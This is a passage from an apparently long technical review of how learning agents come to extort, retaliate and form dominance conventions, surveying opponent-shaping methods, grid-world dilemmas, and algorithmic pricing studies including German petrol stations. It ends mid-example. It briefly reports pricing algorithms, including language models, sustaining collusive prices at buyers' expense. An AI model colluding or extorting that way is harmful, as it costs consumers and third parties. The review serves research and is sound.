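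The researchers tried two training methods, A2C and predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient algorithm. PPI trains a model to predict whole games, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its play toward moves with higher predicted rewards. The model then trains on the new games, and the cycle repeats. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

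Weis and colleagues' explanation starts with the random strategies, which reward an agent for identifying its opponent and adapting its play. This also makes the agent extortable, and the learning agents then learn to extort through their weight updates. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. Later updates reinforced the cooperation.

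Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the setup, support this account. In the first, each agent received either the exact probabilities of a random opponent or a signal that its opponent was another learner. The second removed the random strategies. Both ended in mutual defection. The first is more informative because the agents faced the same mix of opponents as before and only the need to infer who they were was removed. An agent with that information can adapt to the random strategies and defect against other learners. For PPI, the second ablation changed both the opponents and the data on which the model first trained.

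The separate test of the last step gave less uniform results. Two PPI extortioners, trained against each other, moved to cooperation. Pairs of A2C extortioners also did at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. The A2C extortioners had earned more from their frozen victim, about 1.25 a round compared with about 0.9 for PPI. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 a round, so the PPI extortioner was earning less than it would have by cooperating with a willing partner, and had less to lose than the A2C extortioner by switching to cooperation. That may partly explain why the PPI pairs were steadier, although Weis and colleagues attribute the A2C collapses to unstable training.

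These experiments strengthen the case for condition (b), because ordinary algorithms learned extortion even though their updates had no term for shaping. However, the researchers chose the mix of opponents, and without that mix the agents learned neither extortion nor cooperation.

### Later methods, and attempts to reproduce them

Other researchers have modified LOLA to make cooperation more reliable. POLA (proximal learning with opponent-learning awareness) limits how much each update changes the agent's behavior, rather than how much it changes the agent's parameters. LOQA (learning with opponent Q-learning awareness) and Advantage Alignment shape the opponent using estimates of how much it values different actions.

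Their results have proved hard to repeat. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports attempts to reproduce each entrant's published behavior before the DUOS tournament. LOQA reproduced its published policy in one of three runs with the settings from its paper and in none of three with those from its released code. Advantage Alignment had no released code for the prisoner's dilemma, so the researchers rebuilt it on LOQA's code, and it failed in all six runs. They excluded both methods. POLA passed its checks, but the tournament used a variant that had to estimate its opponent's policy from observed moves, and this variant scored only 0.058 against copies of itself on a scale from 0 to 1. These failures suggest that cooperation between these shapers depends on implementation details, but they don't refute the original results, especially where the researchers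 lacked the original code.

COALA-PG finished last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average of 1.54 points a round. This is little evidence about the original method, because no official code exists and the entrant was a reconstruction. The reconstruction reproduced the published exploitation of naive learners but not the cooperation in the mixed group, so the researchers entered a version trained on naive learners alone. That version lacked the mixed-group training that Meulemans and colleagues consider essential. It had also trained on 20 episodes of 10 rounds, while the tournament used 50 episodes of 20. Even against the tournament's naive learner it averaged only 2.02 points a round, compared with 3.88 for M-FOS. The failure to reproduce cooperation in the mixed group is more troubling than the ranking, and an independent test with the original code would help explain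 it.

When DUOS played copies of itself, both agents cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds over all 50 episodes, and in 99.8 percent by the end. Copies from different training runs did about as well, so the agents had not merely adapted to a familiar partner. But the copies had trained on a shared reward, which removes the dilemma. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 points to each copy, a single defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other copy does. DUOS's self-play therefore can't show that mutual extortion turns into cooperation. DUOS did less well against shapers that did not share its reward, averaging 1.73 points against M-FOS and 1.93 against Shaper.

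### Why chicken is different

Condition (c) hardly applies in the prisoner's dilemma, because ordinary learners also end up defecting. In self-play in the DUOS tournament, M-FOS trained only on naive learners scored at most about 0.05 points a round less than the naive learner did, whereas in chicken the same kind of training led to constant crashes.

Pressure also works differently in the prisoner's dilemma than in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gives the other no reason to cooperate, because the other gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An extortioner therefore has to offer some cooperation in return, and when two extortioners respond to each other's offers, both gain. In chicken, a driver who always goes straight can make the other swerve while offering nothing, because the other gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing.

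Naive learning doesn't lead two such drivers to an equal split either. Both drift toward swerving at first, but as in the earlier examples, the one that does so faster ends up with 1 point and the other with 4. Conditional policies such as tit-for-tat can sustain mutual swerving in repeated chicken, but a driver whose opponent already swerves has no reason to adopt one.

The prisoner's dilemma also has this conflict. If X defects in every fourth round and Y always cooperates, X averages 3.5 points and Y 2.25. Both do better than under mutual defection, and X does better than under mutual cooperation, so each player would prefer to be X. In the experiments that ended in cooperation, the two shapers had learned in the same way and at the same time, which favors neither side. Neither Meulemans and colleagues nor Weis and colleagues gave one of two learning shapers a head start or a slower learning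 rate, so it is unknown whether an extortioner that stopped learning first could make the other accept the unequal payoffs.

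## Learned retaliation in simulated social dilemmas

An agent in a matrix game can punish by picking one of two moves, but in a grid world it first has to learn to move, aim and fire, and then to tell when punishing is worthwhile. Several research groups have given deep reinforcement-learning agents that do no opponent shaping a way to hurt each other. The agents learn to do so when this directly earns them reward, but there is much less evidence that they learn to punish when doing so lowers their own reward.

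A designer can program retaliation into an agent, add a reward that encourages it, or train the agent with only its own reward from the game and see whether retaliation appears. Only retaliation that appears with the game reward alone is full evidence for condition (b), that training finds and rewards unresponsive behavior.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to games in which cooperating or defecting takes a long series of actions. Write R for each player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. A two-move game is a social dilemma if

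- R is greater than both P and S;
- 2R is greater than T + S, so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T is greater than R (greed), or P is greater than S (fear), or both.

Chicken involves only greed, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear. To classify a longer game, the researchers sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by a measure of behavior such as how often an agent attacks. They play these policies against each other in every combination and put the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. If these payoffs meet the three requirements, the longer game is a sequential social dilemma.

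In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam in the direction it is facing. A player hit twice disappears for a set number of steps, but the hits themselves don't change either player's score. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and it treated the other agent as part of the environment.

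After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often in versions where apples regrew more slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents with larger networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more too, since an agent benefits from removing its rival only afterwards. But even these agents did not learn to attack when apples regrew fast enough, because one agent couldn't have collected all the apples alone.

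Most versions of Gathering that qualified as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no such time. Shooting back therefore benefits the shooter even if the rival never changes its behavior. A threat, by contrast, harms the agent that carries it out and benefits that agent only if the other side gives in. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired while both were in play, but that rate doesn't distinguish first shots from return fire. Their agents learned aggression from their own reward, but the experiment doesn't show that they learned to retaliate.

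### Retaliation programmed by the designer

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Stastny and colleagues used in their experiments on fairness, comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. In the original version, two copies of an agent first train on their own rewards, which produces a defecting policy. Two more train on the sum of their rewards, which produces a cooperative one. A hand-written rule then switches between the two policies during play:

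1. The agent starts with the cooperative policy.
2. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure and estimates how much the partner gained.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then returns to cooperation.

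Suppose a partner has gained 1 point by cheating and loses 0.1 points for each step in which the agent withholds cooperation. If the designer wants the penalty to be at least twice the gain, the punishment must last at least 20 steps.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, a two-player coin-collecting game also called the Coin Game. The second column below compares each agent's score against a defector with what a defector would have scored in its place. The third shows how much an agent's partner gains by cooperating rather than defecting.

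| Agent | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to a defector's | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger, which defects forever after the first departure from its own cooperative policy, behaved almost exactly like a defector. Two learned policies rarely choose identical moves, even when both are cooperative, so grim trigger soon punished harmless differences. The amTFT agent avoids most of these mistakes because it judges a move by its effect on the partner's reward. The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2.

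Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze the amTFT agent and trained a new, selfish agent against it in Coins. The new agent learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more than they would have if the frozen agent had been a defector. A commitment to retaliate therefore benefits the agent that makes it when the other agent is learning, as condition (a) requires. But training had not produced that commitment. In 100 runs of the same selfish training in Coins, agents learned to take coins of both colors.

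Those agents could not have retaliated in any case, because they saw only the current state of the game and had no record of their partner's past actions. Memory makes retaliation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in the simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning can converge more readily to constant defection than to policies that maintain cooperation.

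### Retaliation encouraged by an added reward

Instead of programming a response, a designer can reward an agent for responding in kind. In Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, "innovators" learn only from their own reward in the game. "Imitators" also receive an extra reward of

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N measures how much an agent's recent actions have helped others. An imitator loses reward if it is either nicer or less nice than the innovator. In some experiments the researchers defined N by hand, and in others the imitator used a network to estimate how the innovator's actions affected its own future reward.

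Their main test was Cleanup, a game for five agents, here one innovator and four imitators. As in CleanUp-lite, someone has to clean the river for apples to grow, and cleaning earns no reward. The agents can fine each other, but the extra reward encourages the imitators to retaliate in a different way, by cleaning less when the innovator does, which leaves fewer apples for everyone. The innovator learned to clean, and the group earned far more than five selfish agents did.

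The researchers measured the strength of this reaction with a network trained to predict the agents' moves. With the hand-defined N, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other pairs. With the learned version, the figures were 0.35 and about 0.2. The imitators also improved results in Harvest, another five-agent game, in which overpicking destroys the apple supply, and in Coins with two agents. In Coins, though, they didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT, whose sharp switch between two policies makes the consequences of cheating easier to learn.

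When Eccles and colleagues took a cooperative innovator from Cleanup and let several copies of it continue training without imitators, cleaning and total reward quickly fell. The innovator had learned to cooperate under pressure from the imitators and stopped once that pressure was gone. The imitators were committed through their reward function. This form of commitment resembles the misreported goals studied by Kolumbus and Nisan, which made a crash look acceptable to a driver's agent.

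Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, rewarded agents directly for punishing others. The agents, which a later study numbers at 12, forage in a grid world for berries of 24 colors, worth 4 points each. One color is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. The delay makes the cause hard to learn. In some versions, eating the poisonous berry is also taboo, and the environment changes the color of any agent that does so. The other agents can see this change, but the offender can't.

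When one agent hits another with a beam, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target carries the mark, the shooter also receives 35, for a net gain of 15, or almost four berries' worth. An agent that fires at others therefore profits only if more than four in seven of those it hits are marked. The agents did learn to punish offenders and avoid the taboo berry, but the environment's rules already defined the offense, marked the offender and rewarded the punishment.

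### Punishing at a profit and at a loss

The size of that payment matters a great deal. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) had five DQN agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both. The researchers compared two payments for punishing a defector. The table shows both alongside the berry game.

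| Setting | Punisher's net result if the target broke the rule | If it did not | Target's loss | Did agents learn to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry game | +15 | −20 | 35 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, low payment | −3 | −10 | 3 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, high payment | +2 | −10 | 3 | Yes |

Every population learned to punish and reached cooperation when the punisher's reward was high, but no population did either when the reward was 5 points lower. Punishment was a threat in the strict sense only with the lower reward, because only then did carrying it out leave the punisher worse off.

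Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped that reputation would make up for what agents lost by punishing. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public reputation by 2, and in some experiments agents could choose partners by reputation. With the low payment, these incentives were not enough to make agents punish.

The experiment's design may partly explain the failure. Under direct punishment, an agent chose its next move based only on the pair's previous moves, which didn't show whether its partner had just punished it. A defector therefore couldn't respond to a punishment by cooperating on the next move. It could only change slowly, as training adjusted its network, and by then it might have a different partner. Costly punishment would have a better chance of working if agents could see that they had been punished.

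Agents trained with reinforcement learning have also learned to pressure others in simpler games. For example, Weis and colleagues' sequence models learned extortion, and ShapeLLM's language models learned exploitation. But neither experiment tested whether agents would give up reward to use a separate punishing action.

### Why a working threat fades

When punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, groups face what biologists call the second-order free-rider problem. Punishment stops free riders from living off cooperators, but, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains, cooperators who never punish get the same benefit without the loss. Over time they displace the punishers, and the original free riders can then return.

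For example, suppose that one of five agents can give up 3 points to make a defector start cooperating, which gives 2 points to each of the four agents other than the defector. Those four gain 8 points in total, but the punisher receives only 2 of them and ends up 1 point worse off, so each would rather someone else did the punishing. Punishing agents that fail to punish raises the same problem, because someone has to give up points to do that too.

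When only two agents play, the punisher gets the whole benefit of its partner's better behavior, so there is no free-rider problem, but a naive learner can still learn to punish less. If the partner defects with probability d and each punishment reduces the punisher's reward by c, then raising the probability of punishment by a small amount u lowers its expected immediate reward by c × d × u. A naive learner's gradient includes this loss but not the effect of punishment on what its partner will learn, so it favors punishing less whenever the partner defects at all. As the threat succeeds, d approaches zero and the gradient disappears. Training then neither weakens nor strengthens the threat directly, but changes elsewhere in a neural network can alter how the agent would respond to a defection it hasn't seen for a long time. Gerstgrasser and Parkes' proof about tit-for-tat concerned the extreme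 case, in which the follower adapts immediately and the leader never has a good experience of punishing.

Dasgupta and Musolesi's successful populations show this dependence on regular offenses. Under direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, but after about 140 episodes they began to target defectors, who were plentiful. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment had dropped to the lowest level of any group in the study, and cooperation had leveled off below what third-party punishment achieved. In populations that couldn't choose their partners, small waves of defection and punishment continued, because punishing a defector earned 2 points and new defections therefore made punishment profitable again. They would not have done so if carrying out the threat had lost the punisher 3 points.

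Populations with third-party punishment, by contrast, cooperated so early that the agents may have had too few defectors to practice punishing, and the agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators.

Köster and colleagues found that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce rules in general. In one version of the berry game, they added a "silly rule" against eating a second, harmless berry. Agents in this version learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. The harmless taboo gave them more practice at catching offenders, and the skill carried over from one kind of offender to the other. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the version of the study published in 2022, reached the same conclusion.

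### Yielding as a convention

In chicken, an aggressive agent can do well without ever taking a loss to punish the other agent, provided the other has learned to yield. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train six agents together on this game, each on its own rewards alone. At the start of each episode, the program randomly pairs the agents, and each pair plays one round. The agents observe only which of the others they are facing. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, it loses 2 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10.

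In the populations the researchers examined closely, every pair settled into a dominance relationship, in which one agent usually went straight and the other usually swerved. They trained 300 populations, which produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. In the rest, the agents could be ranked in a single order from most to least dominant.

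Chance seems to have decided which agent ended up on top, as with two naive learners in chicken. Six agents can form 720 different linear hierarchies. If each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies arose once, 283 populations formed linear ones, and picking 283 times at random from 720 would give about 234 different hierarchies, close to the 231 that the experiment produced. But the outcomes of the 15 pairs were not independent. If a coin toss had decided each pair, only about 2 percent of hierarchies would have been linear. Each agent uses one network against all its opponents, so an early tendency to go straight against one probably carries over to others.

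The hierarchies avoid most crashes. Without a convention, two drivers in the mixed equilibrium would each go straight with probability 5/13, crash in 15 percent of rounds and lose an average of about 0.8 points each per round. In a settled relationship, one driver gets 5 and the other −2, an average of 1.5 per driver. Rachum and colleagues counted a pair as having a dominance relationship when the two agents' rates of going straight differed by more than 0.55. At that threshold, a pair could still crash in up to 45 percent of rounds. As the difference approaches 1, the crash rate must approach zero. The agents' overall rates of going straight did settle near the evenly spaced levels expected if one agent in each pair almost always yielded.

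These payoffs favor unequal outcomes, because a pair with a settled hierarchy earns 3 points in total, while two drivers who both swerve earn nothing. The game therefore does not meet Leibo and colleagues' requirement that 2R be greater than T + S. In the milder version of chicken used earlier, a hierarchy would still prevent crashes, but the pair would earn 5 points instead of the 6 they would get if both swerved.

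The convention also depends on agents recognizing each other. The dominance relationships weakened as the researchers replaced more of the agents' observations with random identities.

Newcomers can learn an existing hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues put some experienced agents in a group with untrained newcomers, assigned each newcomer the position of an agent from the old population, and trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the old hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

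A simple sorting process could explain most of this, even if the experienced agents know nothing about how the newcomers should treat each other. An experienced agent goes straight against agents in positions that ranked below its own and yields to those in positions above. If it ranked between two newcomers' positions, the higher newcomer learns to go straight and the lower one learns to swerve, and they may carry these habits into their own meetings. Two experienced agents chosen at random from a line of six separate, on average, half of all newcomer pairs. If the other half settle by chance, the average fidelity is 75 percent.

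This kind of commitment survives training better than a threat to punish. Each time a subordinate swerves, the dominant agent earns 5 points for going straight, which reinforces that behavior. If the subordinate goes straight, both agents usually lose 10 points, so the subordinate learns to yield again. In preliminary experiments, however, higher learning rates made hierarchies unstable, and agents held a rank for some time before moving to another.

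The experiment supports conditions (a) and (b), because the dominant agents benefited from refusing to yield and learned to do so from their own reward. It doesn't support condition (c), because the agents learned to avoid crashes, and it doesn't settle condition (d). The transmission test measured relationships only among the newcomers, so it doesn't show whether an agent gains a higher rank by arriving first. An experienced agent from the bottom of the old hierarchy may keep yielding.

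Rachum and colleagues trained each population only with its own members, so a convention learned in one population may not work with agents from another. If two agents from unrelated populations met, and each had an even chance of having learned to go straight against an agent in the other's position, both would go straight a quarter of the time. They would average −1.75 points each, compared with 1.5 within a settled population.

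## Learned retaliation in pricing simulations and real markets

Retaliation is easier to detect in a simulated market than in a grid world such as Gathering because a seller's move is a single price. A researcher can change one seller's price for one period and watch how the other responds. Many economists call high prices collusive only if the sellers sustain them through rewards and punishments. Otherwise, the sellers may have failed to find a more profitable price.

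### Two sellers that remember one period

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products and a cost of 1 per unit. In a single-round equilibrium, each would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The sellers chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

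Each seller is a Q-learner that remembers only the two prices charged in the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of prices, so its table holds 225 × 15, or 3,375, estimates. After charging price a in state s, it updates one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over the next price a′. In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The formula has no term for retaliation, but the table can come to reflect it because the estimate includes what the seller can earn after its rival has seen the new price.

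The sellers explore by choosing random prices, with a probability that declines over time. In the main experiment, they choose prices at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2 percent of the time after a million. A session ends once neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

The measure of success is the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

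which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Over 1,000 sessions, it averaged 85 percent. Calvano and colleagues also varied the conditions:

| Condition | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

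The coarse price list alone could produce a gain of up to 12 percent, so the impatient sellers in the last row priced almost competitively. Sellers with no memory also made only modest gains. High profits largely disappeared when sellers couldn't respond to past prices or cared little about the future, as expected if retaliation had sustained those profits.

### The forced price cut

To test for retaliation directly, Calvano and colleagues intervened after learning had ended:

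1. Both sellers start at the prices they have learned to charge.
2. For one period, the researchers force seller A to charge the price that maximizes its immediate profit, given B's current price.
3. Both sellers then follow their learned tables again, and the researchers record their prices.

B cut its price in the next period, and so did A when its forced cut had been small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, A earned less discounted profit than if it had never deviated. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, B cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of A's cut. A's discounted profit fell by 3 to 4 percent.

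The demand formula shows what each side gains and loses. With these settings, seller i sells

e^{4(2 − pᵢ)} / (e^{4(2 − p_A)} + e^{4(2 − p_B)} + 1)

units. The table applies it to approximate prices from this example.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| A's forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.236 |
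| Next period | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Next period, if B had not reacted | 1.56 | 1.78 | 0.353 | 0.204 |

A gains 0.032 from the cut and loses 0.075 a period later. But B's reaction is closer to the warning that Schelling's shopkeeper gives his rival than to a threat in the strict sense, because B earns 0.259 by cutting its price instead of 0.204. Even if A had returned to 1.78 at once, B would have earned more at 1.54 than at 1.78. The reaction can reduce B's profit only by delaying the return to high prices. That loss is probably small, since the sellers' learned responses, averaged over all 225 states, earned within 2 percent of the best possible response to the rival's strategy.

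This helps explain why ordinary Q-learning finds retaliation here, while Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents didn't learn to punish at a loss. Random exploration also helps, because the sellers repeatedly undercut each other by chance and so can learn how to respond. Once exploration ends, a neural network might lose the learned response, but it survives here because Q-learning changes only the table entry it has just used.

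Exploration also explains why Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger. Under that strategy, a random price would soon have set off a lasting price war between the sellers.

### Punishment, or a route back to the old price

A price war after a price cut doesn't prove that the sellers learned to punish cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites Epivent and Lambin's finding that, in the same market, a price war also follows when researchers force one seller to raise its price. The other seller benefits from that increase, so it has nothing to punish.

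Under a simple hypothetical rule, both sellers charge a middle price if they charged the same price last period, and a low price otherwise. If either seller raises or cuts its price once, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the middle. This may make undercutting unprofitable, but the rule responds to any mismatch, so the response alone doesn't show that training selected it as a deterrent. The sellers behave similarly in the session that Calvano and colleagues map in detail. From any pair of prices other than their usual one, they first move toward low prices and then climb back together, even if both had deviated.

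*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* also cites a proof that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can pass the forced-cut test. A complete test would have to check every possible deviation. A seller with one period of memory has 16 possible strategies when there are two prices, and about 4 × 10²⁶⁴ when there are 15.

Another explanation for high prices is that the sellers haven't learned enough. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and found that apparent collusion could result from imperfect exploration. A seller that has rarely tried undercutting a high price may never discover that doing so is profitable. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish random from mechanical exploration and maintain that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion.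 One mechanical method starts the estimated value of every price too high, so a seller tries each price until its estimate falls. In the 2020 experiments, sellers that explored only in this way colluded almost perfectly, but the resulting high prices may not reflect genuine collusion.

Another check is to retrain one seller while holding the other fixed. When Courthoud did this in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the retrained algorithm learned to exploit its colluding rival, and he attributes collusion to the two algorithms having learned at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which each seller, at the prices it reached, was already within an average of 0.2 percent of its best possible profit. A retrained seller could have gained very little there, so differences between the simulations may explain the different results.

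Later studies suggest that both explanations can be right, depending on the run. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports retaliation after a forced cut in every run it retained, with less variation than among the original Q-learners. But about 20 percent of the simulations in which the cut was profitable also showed retaliation, which was too weak to deter the cut and didn't strengthen with further learning. When sellers take turns setting prices, as in Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria if they have few prices to choose from, but increasingly settle into price cycles as the number of prices grows.

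*Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners charge high prices without any punishment, and others under which they adopt a grim trigger. If a deviation is profitable in the short run, the grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least

(deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

With the profits in the example above and a competitive profit of 0.223, this is about 0.24. Sellers far less patient than those in the main experiment would therefore have reason to keep prices high. Neither seller carries out the punishment on the equilibrium path, so sellers with a grim trigger could produce the same price record as sellers with no punishment.

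The practical objection is that learning takes too long. It took an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.6 percent of the same profit today. *Artificial Collusion*, which began as a working paper (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel 2022), concludes in its *Management Science* version that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's own objective. It also points out that the competing firms in these simulations start at the same moment and use the same algorithm and settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. That much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement. In the terms used earlier, a pair of Q-learners is not a learning equilibrium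 if a principal gains by deploying a different algorithm.

Firms could train their pricing algorithms in simulation before using them. To test how well such training carries over, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so the algorithms had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. With further learning, they recovered much of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

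### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can stay high even if neither seller's algorithm encodes a threat. In the paper's simplest market, two sellers compete for a total demand of 1. The cheaper seller gets all of it, and buyers will pay any price up to 1. With 100 equally spaced prices, competition drives the price to at most 0.02.

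One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, looks for a profitable policy against it. One such policy is to draw a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round, ignoring everything the learner does. The learner's no-regret algorithm must then play the best response almost all the time. A price of p wins the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore charges 1/2 and earns an average of 1/4 per round. The optimizer wins whenever it draws a lower price, and earns an average of 1/8. Buyers pay an average of 3/8, far above the competitive price.

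The optimizer can do better by randomizing its price so that it is at least p with probability c/p, for every p between a minimum c and 1. The learner then earns c on average at any price in that range, because its chance of winning is inversely proportional to its price. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, so the optimizer wins almost every time it draws a lower price. The optimizer's average profit is c · ln(1/c), which is highest when c = 1/e. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure numerically for up to 200 possible prices, though the constants they prove are much smaller.

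The learner shares in the profits whatever policy the optimizer uses. If the optimizer averages a profit of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns nearly that much. If the learner also has no swap regret, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the optimizer uses a fixed price distribution and neither seller can gain much by switching to any other algorithm, even one that makes threats.

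High prices are therefore poor evidence of an intent to punish. The optimizer in this equilibrium only draws prices from a fixed distribution, so a ban on retaliatory algorithms wouldn't stop it. Both sellers are optimizing, whereas economists have usually attributed high prices without threats to a failure to optimize. A race to commit wouldn't harm the sellers either. If both used the distribution with c = 1/e, each would still earn about 0.30, whereas two learners of the common mean-based type would compete their profits down almost to nothing. Buyers bear the cost, and sellers can easily raise prices in this model because total demand doesn't fall as prices rise.

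Language models, by contrast, can act as sellers without any training in the market. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, as evidence of price fixing in this kind of competition. Such models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn a pricing strategy, so the objection about time is weaker. But if they retaliate, they did not learn to do so from profits in the market game. They may be drawing on descriptions of price wars in their training text, so their behavior is weak evidence for condition (b), that training finds and rewards unresponsive behavior.

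### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of pricing software in real markets. The software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations used it because firms rarely disclose their pricing technology (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*). They therefore looked for structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

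A station may adopt the software because of local conditions that also affect its margin, the difference between its price and its costs. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those conditions, the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, which means they relied only on the part of a station's adoption that the headquarters' decision predicts. This works if headquarters didn't base its decision on conditions at the individual station.

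In the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, adopting algorithmic pricing raised gas stations' margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins didn't change if one station adopted it and rose by 28 percent if both did.

If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The software also had no effect when only one competing station adopted it, which counts against the idea that one committed algorithm was enough to raise prices. The results fit two algorithms that learned to retaliate, but they don't prove that this happened. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted pricing software developed by a2i Systems, a data analytics company. If rival stations used the same developer's product, its design could have raised margins without either station's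 algorithm learning to punish the other.

### Fast repricing as commitment

A firm can also commit to a pricing rule without any learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that each changes prices at regular intervals, which differ between firms. The faster retailers appear to use automated pricing rules. A fast retailer can react many times before a slower rival next changes its price, so the rival has to choose its price with that reaction in mind.

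Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival, which changes its prices more slowly, has less reason to lower them because it knows that a cut won't win customers.

An invented example shows how much the fast seller can gain. Suppose each seller has no costs and sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price) units. Without commitment, each charges 4 and earns 32. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two rules the fast seller might adopt.

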